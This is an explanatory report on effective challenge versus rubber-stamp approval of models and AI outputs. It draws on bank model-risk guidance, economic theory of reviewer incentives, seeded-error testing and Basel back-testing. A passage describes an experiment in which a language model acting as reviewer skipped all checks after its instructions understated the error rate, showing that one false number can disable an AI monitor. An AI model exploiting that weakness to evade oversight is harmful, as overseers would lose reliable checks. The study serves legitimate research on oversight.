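# What separates genuine challenge of an AI system from rubber-stamp human approval

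## What effective challenge means in bank model validation

Effective challenge is a term from US bank regulation for critical analysis of a model by objective, informed people who can find its limitations and get it changed. Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses, and since at least 2000 their regulators have wanted someone other than a model's builder to examine it. The idea now matters well beyond banking because many rules and company policies for artificial intelligence (AI) rely on a person to approve what an AI system produces. An approval is a rubber stamp, and protects nobody, if the reviewer (anyone whose approval the process requires) would have given it whether or not the work was sound.

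A careful approval and a rubber stamp can look the same from the outside. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, released *Super Intelligence* (2026), a guide for examiners who inspect banks' use of AI. The title comes from the federal government's new name for AI. In a footnote, the OCC said it had prepared the text with AI assistance and added, "The content has been reviewed, edited, and approved by a human."

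Somebody approved the guidance document, but the footnote would be the same whether that person checked each statement about banking practice against a source or read the draft once for tone. The OCC may well have been careful, and the stakes are low for guidance that its authors expect to update regularly. The stakes would be much higher if the same sentence appeared under a batch of refused mortgages or a safety assessment of a new AI system.

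Banks faced this problem with their own models long before generative AI, and their regulators have written down what they think a real review involves.

### What a validator looks at

*Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and the OCC and known to bankers as SR 11-7, defines a model as a quantitative method that applies theories and assumptions to turn input data into estimates. Suppose a bank lends money for used cars. Its analysts use the records of 50,000 loans that its branches made between 2015 and 2019 to fit a formula that converts an applicant's income, existing debts and recent missed payments into a probability of default within two years. The bank lends to anyone below 8%, so it accepts an applicant at 2% and rejects one at 15%. Some years later, the bank starts taking applications through a website, and its managers want to use the same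 formula there.

The formula's most important assumption for the website is that people who apply online default about as often as branch customers with the same income, debts and payment record. The model depends on this assumption even if nobody has written it down.

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. Sometimes the model contains an error, as when an analyst enters monthly income where the formula expects annual income, making every estimate wrong. Sometimes a bank uses a sound model in a situation it doesn't suit, which is the worry about the website. Misuse is harder to catch because the arithmetic is right and the formula has worked for years.

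Model validation is a review of whether a model works as intended and where it fails, usually done by people who did not build it. The validator reads the developers' documentation, reruns parts of the analysis, tries other approaches and reports what the model cannot do. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* gives the fullest account of the job. The agency, which insures US bank deposits, adopted the 2011 text in 2017 with technical changes. Under the guidance, a bank that finds significant deficiencies should not use the model, or should use it only under tight limits, until someone resolves them. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. For the car loans, a validator might let the branches keep using the formula but cap the number of website loans until the bank has seen how they perform.

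### The three parts of validation

Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design. The validator of the car-loan formula asks why the developers chose those inputs, what published research supports the choice, and how a rival formula would compare. She also does a sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly to see how much the estimate moves. If a 1% drop in income moves someone from a 4% chance of default to 9%, the model is unstable. The FDIC also tells banks to assess whether the development data represent their actual customers, especially when they use a model for a new product. A good validator would raise the website at this point, before the bank has made any online loans. She could not yet settle the matter, because she would only have a reason to think online applicants may differ, and the developers would have reasons to think they do not.

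Ongoing monitoring begins once the model is in use. It includes process verification, which means confirming that the inputs are accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval. It also includes benchmarking, which means comparing the model's estimates with another model's. The bank might buy scores from a credit bureau and look for applicants on whom the two models disagree. The regulators caution banks against taking false comfort when the models agree. If the bureau also built its score on branch lending, both models could be wrong about website customers in the same way.

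Monitoring also covers overrides, the cases in which staff set the model's output aside. If loan officers approve 300 applicants whom the model rejected, and these borrowers repay as reliably as everyone else, that is evidence against the model. According to the FDIC, a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve results, is often a sign that the model needs revision.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. In back-testing, its usual form, the bank compares forecasts with results for a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose the bank has made 2,000 website loans, and the formula gave each a default probability close to 4%. The bank should see about 80 defaults. The count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 8.8, so if the formula is right, the count should fall between 63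 and 97 roughly 95% of the time. If the count is 120, far outside that range, the validator has to work out whether the developers left out something important, gave the formula the wrong shape, or were unlucky.

Back-testing is the strongest evidence a validator can get, but it comes late and has gaps. The calculation above treats each default as independent. When a large local employer closes, many borrowers default together, so the range should be wider than 63 to 97. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and it can't fully check a two-year forecast until two years have passed. For models with long forecast horizons, the regulators recommend early-warning measures (here, perhaps, the share of borrowers who miss a payment in the first three months) but insist that these cannot replace the full back-test. A formula that the bank has tested only in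 years of low unemployment can look accurate and yet badly understate losses in a recession, and the regulators singled out calm periods as a time when validation matters.

### Incentives, competence and influence

A bank can complete all these exercises and learn nothing if the people doing them do not want to find problems, would not recognise them, or cannot get anyone to act on them. The Federal Reserve and the OCC therefore made effective challenge depend on a combination of incentives, competence and influence.

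The regulators say incentives to challenge a model are stronger when challengers are more separate from developers and when pay practices and corporate culture support challenge. The validator should have no stake in whether the model passes. She has one if the head of car lending sets her bonus and the website launch is waiting for her signature. The FDIC text suggests tying pay and performance ratings directly to the quality of validations and the degree of critical, unbiased review. The agencies did not explain how a bank would measure that quality, and a bank could easily get it wrong by counting completed validations per quarter, which rewards speed.

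The regulators treated separation as a means to an end, writing that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes". They let developers do some of the validation work themselves if an independent party reviews it critically and does further work.

Competence means technical knowledge, modelling skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. A statistician who has never seen a car-loan application may not think to ask whether online applicants enter their own incomes without providing a payslip. The developer is an important source of information, but the validator cannot treat the developer as objective or as the only source. This is hard when only the developer understands the code.

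Influence is the power to get a challenge acted on. It comes from explicit authority, stature within the organisation and support from higher management. Validators need authority to challenge developers and users and to report their findings upward, and their boss needs enough rank to ensure that somebody deals with those findings. One practical sign of influence, suggested by the FDIC, is a pattern of cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of a model, because of validation. This is a better sign than an organisation chart, but it can mislead. A validator who extracts many trivial changes will look influential, and one who works alongside excellent developers may have few changes to show.

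The regulators saw limits to the challenge that a model's everyday users provide. Managers do question models that hurt them, and that can be healthy. But users concentrate on whatever affects their own measured performance or pay, they may hold back where they regard change as expensive, and they are "less likely to challenge an outcome that results in an advantage for them". At the car-loan bank, the sales manager will complain when the formula rejects a customer who looks good to her, but not when it approves too many. If the analysts adjust the formula in response to complaints, they will correct its excessive caution but not its excessive optimism, and after several rounds it will have become more lenient without anyone intending it. The same worry applies to anyone who approves the output of a system that makes their own work easier.

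### From the 2000 bulletin to the 2026 guidance

Much of this predates 2011. The OCC's bulletin *Model Validation* (2000) reported several cases in which decision makers had relied on erroneous estimates or read model results too broadly, with serious consequences for their banks, and many more in which banks had escaped large losses only by luck. It called for independent review of a model's logic, comparison with other models, and comparison of predictions with later events, which is close to the three parts of the 2011 guidance. Some of its advice was more concrete than anything that followed. For example, it said banks should check their assumptions about how quickly borrowers repay mortgages early against actual repayments every month. If repayments differ from the projection in the same direction for several months, the assumption is biased.

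The OCC also warned that people can alter a model to disguise losses or to evade a risk limit, which is a ceiling on a measured risk that should force action when breached. A modest change in an assumption can be enough, and senior managers will generally not notice. This warning is relevant to JPMorgan's approval of a flawed risk model in 2012. One remedy required internal audit to verify that no model entered production without the validators' formal approval. That check would catch a missing approval, but not one given without real scrutiny. At a later conference on credit models, an OCC speaker came closer to describing effective challenge, saying that validation includes "monitoring for evidence that contradicts the model". The closing slides, the OCC's *Validation of Credit Rating and Scoring Models*, stressed that validation was not a "pass-fail" test.

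The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which has the same text as SR 11-7, replaced the agency's 2000 bulletin. It expanded the guidance beyond validation to cover how banks build, use and govern models, and it made effective challenge a guiding principle.

That text stood for fifteen years, until the three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and says it requires expertise, sufficient independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing to bring about change. Expertise and standing are nearly the same as the old criteria of competence and influence, but the incentives criterion has been narrowed to independence. The agencies dropped the passages on validators' pay and corporate culture, along with the warning about users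 who do not question results that favour them. In place of that warning, they observe that managers may raise questions about a model's methods, particularly when the outcomes are unexpected.

The agencies also wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review and not on organisational structure. Given the 2011 line about actions and outcomes, this is a smaller change than it sounds, and it is sensible because a separate validation department with its own director can still approve everything. But rigour is harder for an outsider to check than a reporting line, because judging it takes expertise and access to the work itself. A bank that dissolves its separate validation team can now cite the guidance in its defence, and an examiner who disagrees will have to read the validations.

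The 2011 text called for a review of each model at least once a year, but under SR 26-2 the timing varies with the model. SR 26-2 also has no direct counterpart to the 2011 instruction to withhold or tightly restrict a model with significant deficiencies. A bank with an urgent business need may start using a model before validation is complete if it gives more attention to the model's limitations and sets suitable controls. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

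The most far-reaching change in SR 26-2 may be that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism against a banking organization". A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. So an examiner who finds that nobody ever challenged the car-loan formula cannot object merely because the bank ignored the new guidance. She would have to show that the neglect was unsafe or unlawful, which is easier after losses occur than before. How much the banks' customers lose from this change depends on how examiners used the old guidance, and people still disagree about whether examiners themselves encouraged paperwork.

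The agencies excluded generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that take actions, such as sending a payment) because they considered both novel and rapidly evolving. Other AI models are still covered, so SR 26-2 applies to a machine-learning version of the car-loan formula but not to a chatbot that interviews applicants and recommends a decision. A bank's own risk management should guide its choice of controls for the excluded systems. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the guidance, the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future." By early December 2026, more than seven months later, there was no sign that they had.

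Supervisors have already begun to examine how banks use AI. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations. In September, Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reported that the umbrella group of the state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. According to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026), federal agencies had "spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance", and state attorneys general wanted Congress to reverse that direction.

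The OCC's November framework sets no new expectations for banks, and some model-risk principles "may be instructive" for the systems it covers, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework generally uses "human in the loop" to mean review and approval before anyone uses an output or the system carries out an action. This definition specifies when the human acts but not what the human has to test, so a bank could meet it with an employee who approves everything without testing it. The framework does keep the older idea of challenge, because the OCC included a component on independent challenge.

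### A working definition

The regulators' definition describes who should challenge a model and with what powers. It is less useful for judging from a finished review whether any challenge took place. The rest of this report uses its own definition, which no agency has adopted: a review is a challenge if its verdict would probably have been different had a key assumption been false, and if an adverse verdict changes what happens.

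Suppose the car-loan bank gives its website plan to a reviewer with a checklist. He confirms that the formula is in the bank's inventory of models, that a development report exists and has a paragraph on whether the data are representative, that someone has attached a back-test of the branch loans, and that the head of car lending has signed. This is a procedural check, which confirms that the required steps, documents and signatures exist. Everything is in order, so he approves the plan. If website customers for whom the formula predicts a 4% default rate actually defaulted at 6%, he would still approve it, because the inventory entry, the report and the signature would be the same.

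An assumption test is a check whose result would probably differ if a given assumption of the model were false. To test whether online applicants behave like branch customers, the reviewer could have the bank make 2,000 trial loans through its website, and get its managers to agree beforehand that more than 97 defaults will block the wider launch. If online applicants do behave like branch customers, the trial should produce about 80 defaults, and the chance of more than 97 is only about one in forty. If they default at 6%, the expected number is 120, and the chance of 97 or fewer is less than one in fifty. The trial would be slow and could be expensive. The bank might get a rougher answer within weeks by buying records of other lenders' online loans and running the formula on them.

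Procedural checks are still useful. If the development report had not mentioned that the data came from branches, the reviewer might not have known which assumption to test. A procedural check can also test a different assumption itself. For example, comparing the code on the website with the code the validators approved tests whether the bank is running the model it validated, although it gives no information about online borrowers.

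The second half of the definition matters as much as the first. Suppose the trial ends with 120 defaults and the reviewer writes a critical report, but the bank launches anyway because the advertising has already started. The test was good and the bank learned something true from it, but the outcome is the same as if the reviewer had been a rubber stamp.

A definition of this sort is hard to apply because it depends on what a reviewer would have decided in circumstances that did not arise. Nobody can determine that from a single approval, including the OCC's approval of its own AI-assisted framework. An outsider would need to know which tests the reviewer ran and what results would have led to a refusal, or see how the same reviewer handles work known to be bad.

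## When checking carries information, and how to measure it

A reviewer who approves without checking may be lazy, or she may have decided that checking is not worth her time. Economists have studied people in her position since at least the 1980s, and their models help explain when an approval carries information.

### Why a sensible reviewer signs without looking

Suppose an AI system drafts credit memos for the car-loan bank, and an employee must approve each memo before it goes to the lending desk. She can glance at it and sign, or spend 20 minutes comparing its figures with the applicant's documents. Let p be the chance that a memo is defective, c the cost of the full check, and s her stake, meaning what she personally loses when she approves a defective memo. Her detection rate, the share of defective memos she rejects or corrects, is d₀ if she glances and d₁ if she checks.

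If she glances, her expected loss is p(1 − d₀)s. If she checks, it is c + p(1 − d₁)s. Checking is the better choice for her only when

p × (d₁ − d₀) × s > c.

In words, the chance of a defect, times the gain in detection, times her own stake, must exceed the cost of the check.

Suppose a glance catches 5% of defects, a full check catches 80%, and each bad memo she approves eventually leads to ten hours of rework and awkward meetings for her. When 10% of memos are defective, a full check takes 20 minutes and saves her an average of 0.10 × 0.75 × 600 = 45 minutes, so she checks. If the vendor then improves the system so that only 2% of memos are defective, the same check saves her only 9 minutes, so she signs after a glance. A full check saves her more time than it takes only when more than about 4.4% of memos are defective.

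Before the upgrade, 10% of memos were defective and the reviewer missed a fifth of those, so 2.0% of all memos reached the lending desk with a defect. After the upgrade, 2% are defective and she misses nearly all of them, so 1.9% reach the desk with a defect. The system makes a fifth as many mistakes, but the desk receives almost as many defective memos as before, and nearly all of the benefit is the time the reviewer saves.

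Whether the bank should mind her skipping checks depends on how much it loses from a bad memo. If a bad memo loses the bank 100 hours, a check is worth 90 minutes to the bank even at a 2% defect rate, and the bank would want her to keep checking until the rate fell below 0.44%. Between 0.44% and 4.4%, the bank wants checks that she has no reason to carry out, and a steadily improving system will pass through that range. Below 0.44%, the check isn't worth the time for her or the bank, and the bank might as well stop requiring her signature.

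The condition makes the reviewer look better than she is in two ways. It leaves out false alarms, where she rejects a sound memo and has to argue with the sales manager. It also assumes she knows p, when she is acting only on her belief about the defect rate. She forms that belief from the defects she finds, so once she stops looking she will find very few, and her confidence in the system will grow for no good reason. Something like this may be happening in software. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that over time reviewers approved more of the code written by AI agents and left 28% fewer comments, although some of that may be justified trust.

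Better information does not necessarily fix the problem. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who knows exactly how accurate she and the AI are. She sometimes accepts the AI's answer even though her own would more likely be right, because the gain in accuracy is too small to justify the effort of working out her own answer.

The condition suggests raising the reviewer's stake, but the evidence that this works is thin. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not make raters more accurate overall. On questions the AI had got wrong, raters working without AI help scored 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Those questions were probably harder for people too, so the bonus may have made raters try harder where extra effort helped.

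The other remedy is to make checking easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, treats skimming as a decision in which the reviewer weighs effort against benefit. It describes research in which people engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more noticeable. The guide's rule is that verification "must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance", which is hard to meet because uncritical acceptance requires nothing from the reviewer until something goes wrong.

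AI help can also change who agrees to review. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academic peer review, where a scholar invited to review a paper can decline, do the work, or accept and let an AI system do most of it. In the model, once AI is capable enough, less conscientious scholars who used to decline start accepting and letting AI do most of the work. The journal gets more reviewers but less effort per review.

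### What happened when a language model chose how much to check

A real reviewer can choose how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, modelled this choice with a formula from search theory. If κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an existing defect, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). A defect takes R minutes to repair if she finds it and s minutes later on if she misses it. The first minute of checking is worthwhile only if p × (s − R)/κ is greater than 1, which is the earlier condition with the gain in detection measured per minute. She should therefore not check at all if the defect rate, p, is below κ/(s − R).

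With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and s at 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. When p is above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(p / threshold), or about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts are defective and about 4 minutes when 2% are. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with a defect. In this model, a better AI system makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the share of drafts that go out with a defect, until its defect rate falls to the threshold and checking stops. This result no longer held exactly when Lijo changed the search formula. Lijo also counted all the time lost downstream, whoever loses it. If only 60 of the 600 minutes affect the reviewer, her threshold rises to 10%.

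In the model, trusting the system too much can lose more time than trusting it too little. A reviewer who thinks the system errs a tenth as often as it does can save about 12 minutes a task but cause a net loss of about 33 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra defects. A reviewer who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses only about 7 minutes.

Lijo then ran an experiment with language models instead of people as reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed one-page briefs containing nine figures from three companies' financial filings. Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of the briefs. The model could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 10 hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and an error lost 600, so checking every figure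 saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs were defective.

When the instructions gave the true error rate, the model behaved much as the simple condition predicts. At 2% it checked nothing in three reviews out of four, at 5% it checked every line in just over half, and at 10% and above it always checked everything. Lijo then gave it briefs of which 30% were defective, but the instructions put the rate at 3%. The model made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it had the true rate. The understated rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes later.

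In another version, Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified and then did not check anything.

In these trials, the model corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed it. The 16 misses all came from reviews in which it never opened such a line. Because the failure was entirely in the decision not to look, a reviewer who was better at spotting errors but held the same false belief would have done no better.

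This small study tested one model, with the costs written into its instructions. A model calculating with numbers it was given is very different from a tired employee, so the study is weak evidence about how people behave. It is more relevant to the growing practice of having one AI system check another, because an operator can stop the reviewer from checking by putting one wrong number in its instructions.

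### Formal and real authority

So far the reviewer has only had to say yes or no to a finished memo, but many approvals involve choosing among options that the person signing barely understands. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

In their model, a superior (such as a board of directors) has formal authority over a subordinate (the management) who looks for projects. The superior has probability E of learning what each project is worth, and she can raise E with more effort. The subordinate has probability e of learning the same thing. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes the project he likes best, worth αB to her on average. α, between 0 and 1, measures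 how far their interests agree.

When she knows nothing, her best move is to approve his proposal, because it benefits her on average, while some of the alternatives are disastrous and she can't tell which. Aghion and Tirole say that she "rubber-stamps" it. He then has the real authority, although she still has the formal authority. Signing is rational by the time the proposal reaches her desk, so the decision that matters is her earlier one about how much to learn.

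The superior's expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the effort of learning, where E is the probability that she becomes informed, e is the probability that her subordinate does, α is the probability that his preferred choice is also hers, and B is her stake. A small increase in E is therefore worth (1 − αe)B to her, so she investigates more when her stake is higher and less when the subordinate is diligent or shares her interests. If α and e are both 0.5, becoming informed is worth 0.75B, but if both are 0.95, it is worth only about 0.10B. A reliable and well-meaning subordinate gives his superior very little reason to find out what he is doing, and the same would be true of a reliable AI system.

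Overload makes this worse by making learning harder, and urgency takes away the time for it. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to approve a document if they get involved only after receiving it. A person who first sees an AI system's work when it is finished and due is in the same position.

Rubber-stamping has a benefit in Aghion and Tirole's theory. A subordinate has more reason to look for good projects when his superior rarely overrules him, so a superior who investigates everything will get less initiative. But this applies to open-ended choices. Aghion and Tirole accept that closer monitoring improves behaviour where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or cheating on taxes. A wrong income figure in a credit memo is an error of this kind.

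In the model, the subordinate may hold information that would make investigation easier, but he shares it only if he expects to gain more from an informed superior than he loses in real authority. When their interests are far apart, he keeps it to himself, so the developers whom a validator most needs to question may have the least reason to help her. In one variant, an uninformed superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful project. A reviewer who can't judge an AI system as a whole could likewise withhold her signature until the developers provide such evidence.

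### When the reviewer and the reviewed share an interest

Aghion and Tirole's superior makes the decision herself, but organisations often rely on a third person to inspect the work and report. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) gives the example of a worker who makes parts, an engineer who counts the faulty ones in a sample, and an owner who sees only that the parts have arrived.

If the engineer earns a fixed wage and has no private dealings with the worker, he has no reason to lie, so the owner learns the true count and can reward the worker accordingly. But if the engineer and the worker can do each other favours that the owner can't see, both gain when the engineer reports fewer faults and they share the benefit. The owner, who understands this, learns nothing from the report, even though the inspection still takes place and the engineer may well know exactly how many parts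 are bad. In this example, the owner would do better not to employ an engineer.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) added a version in which the worker pays the supervisor beforehand to stop monitoring. That is closer to a rubber stamp, because a supervisor who hasn't monitored has nothing to conceal.

Tirole thought that the favours were usually not money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and were poor sources of information about their own workshops. Similarly, a validator who has shared an office with the developers for six years may go easy on them without being bribed. Tirole argued that long relationships help such coalitions hold together, and that this helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and civil servants who move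 between posts.

He also thought it explained bureaucracy, because an organisation that cannot trust its supervisors' reports will tend to rely on impersonal rules instead of their judgement. This may be one reason procedural checks are so common, since anyone can verify that a signature exists without trusting the person who signed.

Tirole's bleak result depends on the owner seeing only delivery. If a later outcome, such as customer returns, is related to the quality of the parts, the owner can tie the engineer's pay to it and give him a reason to be strict. The same logic supports comparing reviewers' verdicts with later outcomes, or sending someone to repeat a sample of their inspections, as researchers did with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India.

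### Two reviewers with nearly the same approval rate

Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, examine the same 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are defective. Each wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 sound outputs, which is their false-alarm rate. Ana catches 80% of the defects and Ben catches 5%.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Defective outputs rejected (of 20) | 16 | 1 |
| Sound outputs rejected (of 980) | 49 | 49 |
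| Total approved | 935 | 950 |
| Defective outputs approved | 4 | 19 |
| Share of approved outputs that are defective | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Ben's approval carries no information about whether an output is defective. Outputs were defective 2% of the time before he reviewed them, and the ones he approved are also defective 2% of the time. This happens whenever a reviewer's detection rate equals his false-alarm rate, because he is then no more likely to reject a bad output than a good one.

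Their approval rates are 93.5% and 95.0%, and nobody could tell from those figures which of them was reading the work. Someone who rejected 65 outputs at random would match Ana's approval rate but let through about 19 of the 20 defects. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, reaches the same conclusion about records that contain only accept and reject decisions.

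Scoring the reviewers on how often they were right would be worse, because it would reward approving everything. Ana gave the correct verdict on 947 outputs and Ben on 932, but a person who approved every output would have been right 980 times.

The outputs they rejected are more revealing. About a quarter of Ana's 65 rejections were real defects, compared with one in 50 of Ben's. Someone could check both sets quickly, and that would expose Ben, but it would not give Ana's detection rate, which also depends on the defects she missed. Finding those means checking the approved outputs, where defects are scarce. A random sample of 200 from each reviewer's approvals would contain about one defect for Ana and four for Ben, and counts that small depend heavily on chance.

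### Overrides and blind second reviews

Organisations already collect some of this evidence. A bank can use its record of overrides to judge its staff as well as the model. If loan officers turn down applicants whom the system recommended, and similar applicants elsewhere mostly repay, the officers are raising false alarms. If they never turn anyone down, the bank needs a rough estimate of the defect rate to interpret that. If 2% of outputs are defective, a reviewer who catches 80% of defects has about a 20% chance of finding none in 100 outputs, but less than a 1% chance of finding none in 300. A long run without overrides is therefore a warning sign, unless the system has become far more reliable than the evidence shows.

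As in back-testing, the obstacle is that refused applicants never get the chance to repay. The bank could follow a small random share of the overridden recommendations anyway. That is acceptable for modest car loans but not for drug doses.

A blind second review gives an estimate of a reviewer's detection rate without waiting for outcomes. Another reviewer examines the same outputs without seeing the original verdicts. Suppose Ana finds 16 defects, the second reviewer finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. Ana caught 12 of the second reviewer's 15, which suggests a detection rate of 80%. The estimated total is 16 × 15 / 12 = 20 defects, including one that neither reviewer found.

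This works only if the two reviewers miss things independently. If both miss the same kinds of defect, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too high. AI reviewers appear to have this problem. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, had five language models from four companies review 150 code changes, and none of the five found anything in 19 of them.

An imperfect second review can still be useful for comparing groups. As Lijo points out, an audit that misses the same share of defects in two groups makes the difference between them look smaller but cannot create a difference where none exists. The auditor must not know which group an output came from.

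### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known defect placed among real outputs to see whether reviewers catch it. Because the tester knows where the defects are, nobody has to search the approved outputs for them. Seeding is also much faster than waiting for natural defects, since 59 of them would take about 2,950 outputs to appear at a 2% defect rate.

To claim with 95% confidence that a reviewer detects at least 95% of errors, an organisation needs the reviewer to catch 59 seeded errors out of 59. If the true detection rate were only 95%, the chance of catching all n seeded errors would be 0.95ⁿ, and this must be no more than 5%. Solving 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05 gives n ≥ ln 20 / −ln 0.95, or 58.4. The chance is 5.1% for 58 out of 58 and 4.8% for 59 out of 59. If the reviewer misses one error, the organisation needs 92 catches out of 93 to make the same claim.

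Even an excellent reviewer who catches 98% of defects has only about a 30% chance of catching all 59. Exposing a rubber stamp is far easier, and an organisation that has tested nobody could do it in an afternoon. If the pass mark is five out of ten seeded errors, a reviewer like Ana will pass more than 99% of the time and one like Ben almost never will.

The same arithmetic can show that no review is needed. Lijo found no natural errors in 140 drafts from the AI system that wrote his briefs. If those drafts count as independent, the system's error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence, which is under the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worthwhile. He could have justified skipping the review at those stakes only after someone had checked those 140 drafts.

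Airports have used seeded errors for years. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener then learns whether she caught it, and her supervisors get a record of her hits and misses.

One reason for doing this is the low-prevalence effect: people searching through images tend to miss things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described it in 2005, and Lijo cites their paper when he concedes that his own experiment could not test for it. The effect is separate from the checking condition. A screener who is trying hard and has a lot at stake may still miss a gun because she has not seen one in months.

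Seeding can therefore improve reviewing as well as measure it. Test images make targets more common, and if a missed test counts against the screener, they also raise the p and the s in her checking condition. Adding 59 seeded errors to 1,000 outputs that contain 20 natural defects raises the defect rate from 2% to about 7.5%. People may therefore perform better during a test than without one, so an organisation that tests for one week a year learns only how its people work during that week. Seeding a few errors all year would give a more representative figure, but someone would have to remove every seeded error that reviewers miss before a customer sees it.

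Seeded errors may also be easier to find than real ones. Kumar and colleagues tested models on 100 small pieces of code into which they had inserted standard bugs, and on 50 real bug fixes from well-known software projects. They scored the models on F1, which combines the share of real problems found with the share of reported problems that are real, and runs from 0 to 1. The best model scored 0.847 on the seeded bugs and 0.066 on the real ones.

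That gap is probably exaggerated. The typical seeded example was 5 lines long and the typical real one was 117, so length alone could account for a good part of it. The researchers also had no human list of the real bugs, so they treated all code that a programmer had removed or changed as the location of a bug, although some of those edits were only tidying up. The same model scored 0.364 on a separate set of 50 real code changes for which people had written down the problems worth finding. That is still less than half its score on seeded bugs, and it seems a fairer guide to the size of the problem, though the two sets differ in other ways too.

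The measured detection rate also depends on which errors are seeded. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewing model caught 89% of the wrong figures taken from another company's accounts, which made the same number appear twice in the brief. It caught between 44% and 67% of the other kinds. A tester who seeded only the first kind would have reported a misleadingly high detection rate. Seeded errors should resemble the mistakes a system really makes, so somebody has to find some real ones first.

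### How often the Basel back-test passes a bad model

Back-testing compares forecasts with actual market outcomes, so it needs no seeded test cases. The best-known version applies to value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on a stated share of days. This back-test dates from the *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), published by the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors that sets capital standards. The committee still uses it.

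The committee's current rules, in *Internal models approach*, require a bank to calculate a one-day VaR that its losses should stay within on 99% of days. Over 250 trading days, about a year, the bank counts the exceptions, or days when its loss exceeded the VaR. An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions on average. Up to four put the bank in the green zone, with no penalty. Five to nine put it in the amber zone, where the multiplier that helps set its capital requirement rises from 1.50 to between 1.70 and 1.92. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier is 2.00 and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model.

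A bad model whose VaR covers only 98% of days has exceptions twice as often as it should. If days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is C(250, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For zero to four exceptions this gives 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%, which add up to a 43.9% chance of a green result. The committee publishes the same calculation for worse models in its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

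| Share of days the VaR really covers | Average exceptions in 250 days | Chance of green | Chance of avoiding red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | almost 100% |
| 98% | 5.0 | 43.9% | 97.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 77.9% |
| 96% | 10.0 | 2.7% | 45.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.5% |

In the terms used for Ana and Ben, the line between green and amber has a detection rate of 56% for a model that covers 98% of days and a false-alarm rate of 10.8% for one that covers 99%. A supervisor who initially thought the two equally likely should still put the chance of the bad model at about one in three after a green year. The result depends on whether the assumption is true, so this is a real test, but a weak one.

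The committee created an amber zone because, as it acknowledged, no single cut-off could keep both kinds of error low. More data would help. With 1,000 trading days and a green zone set by the same rule, the 98% model would pass only about one time in ten. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and few banks keep a trading model unchanged for that long.

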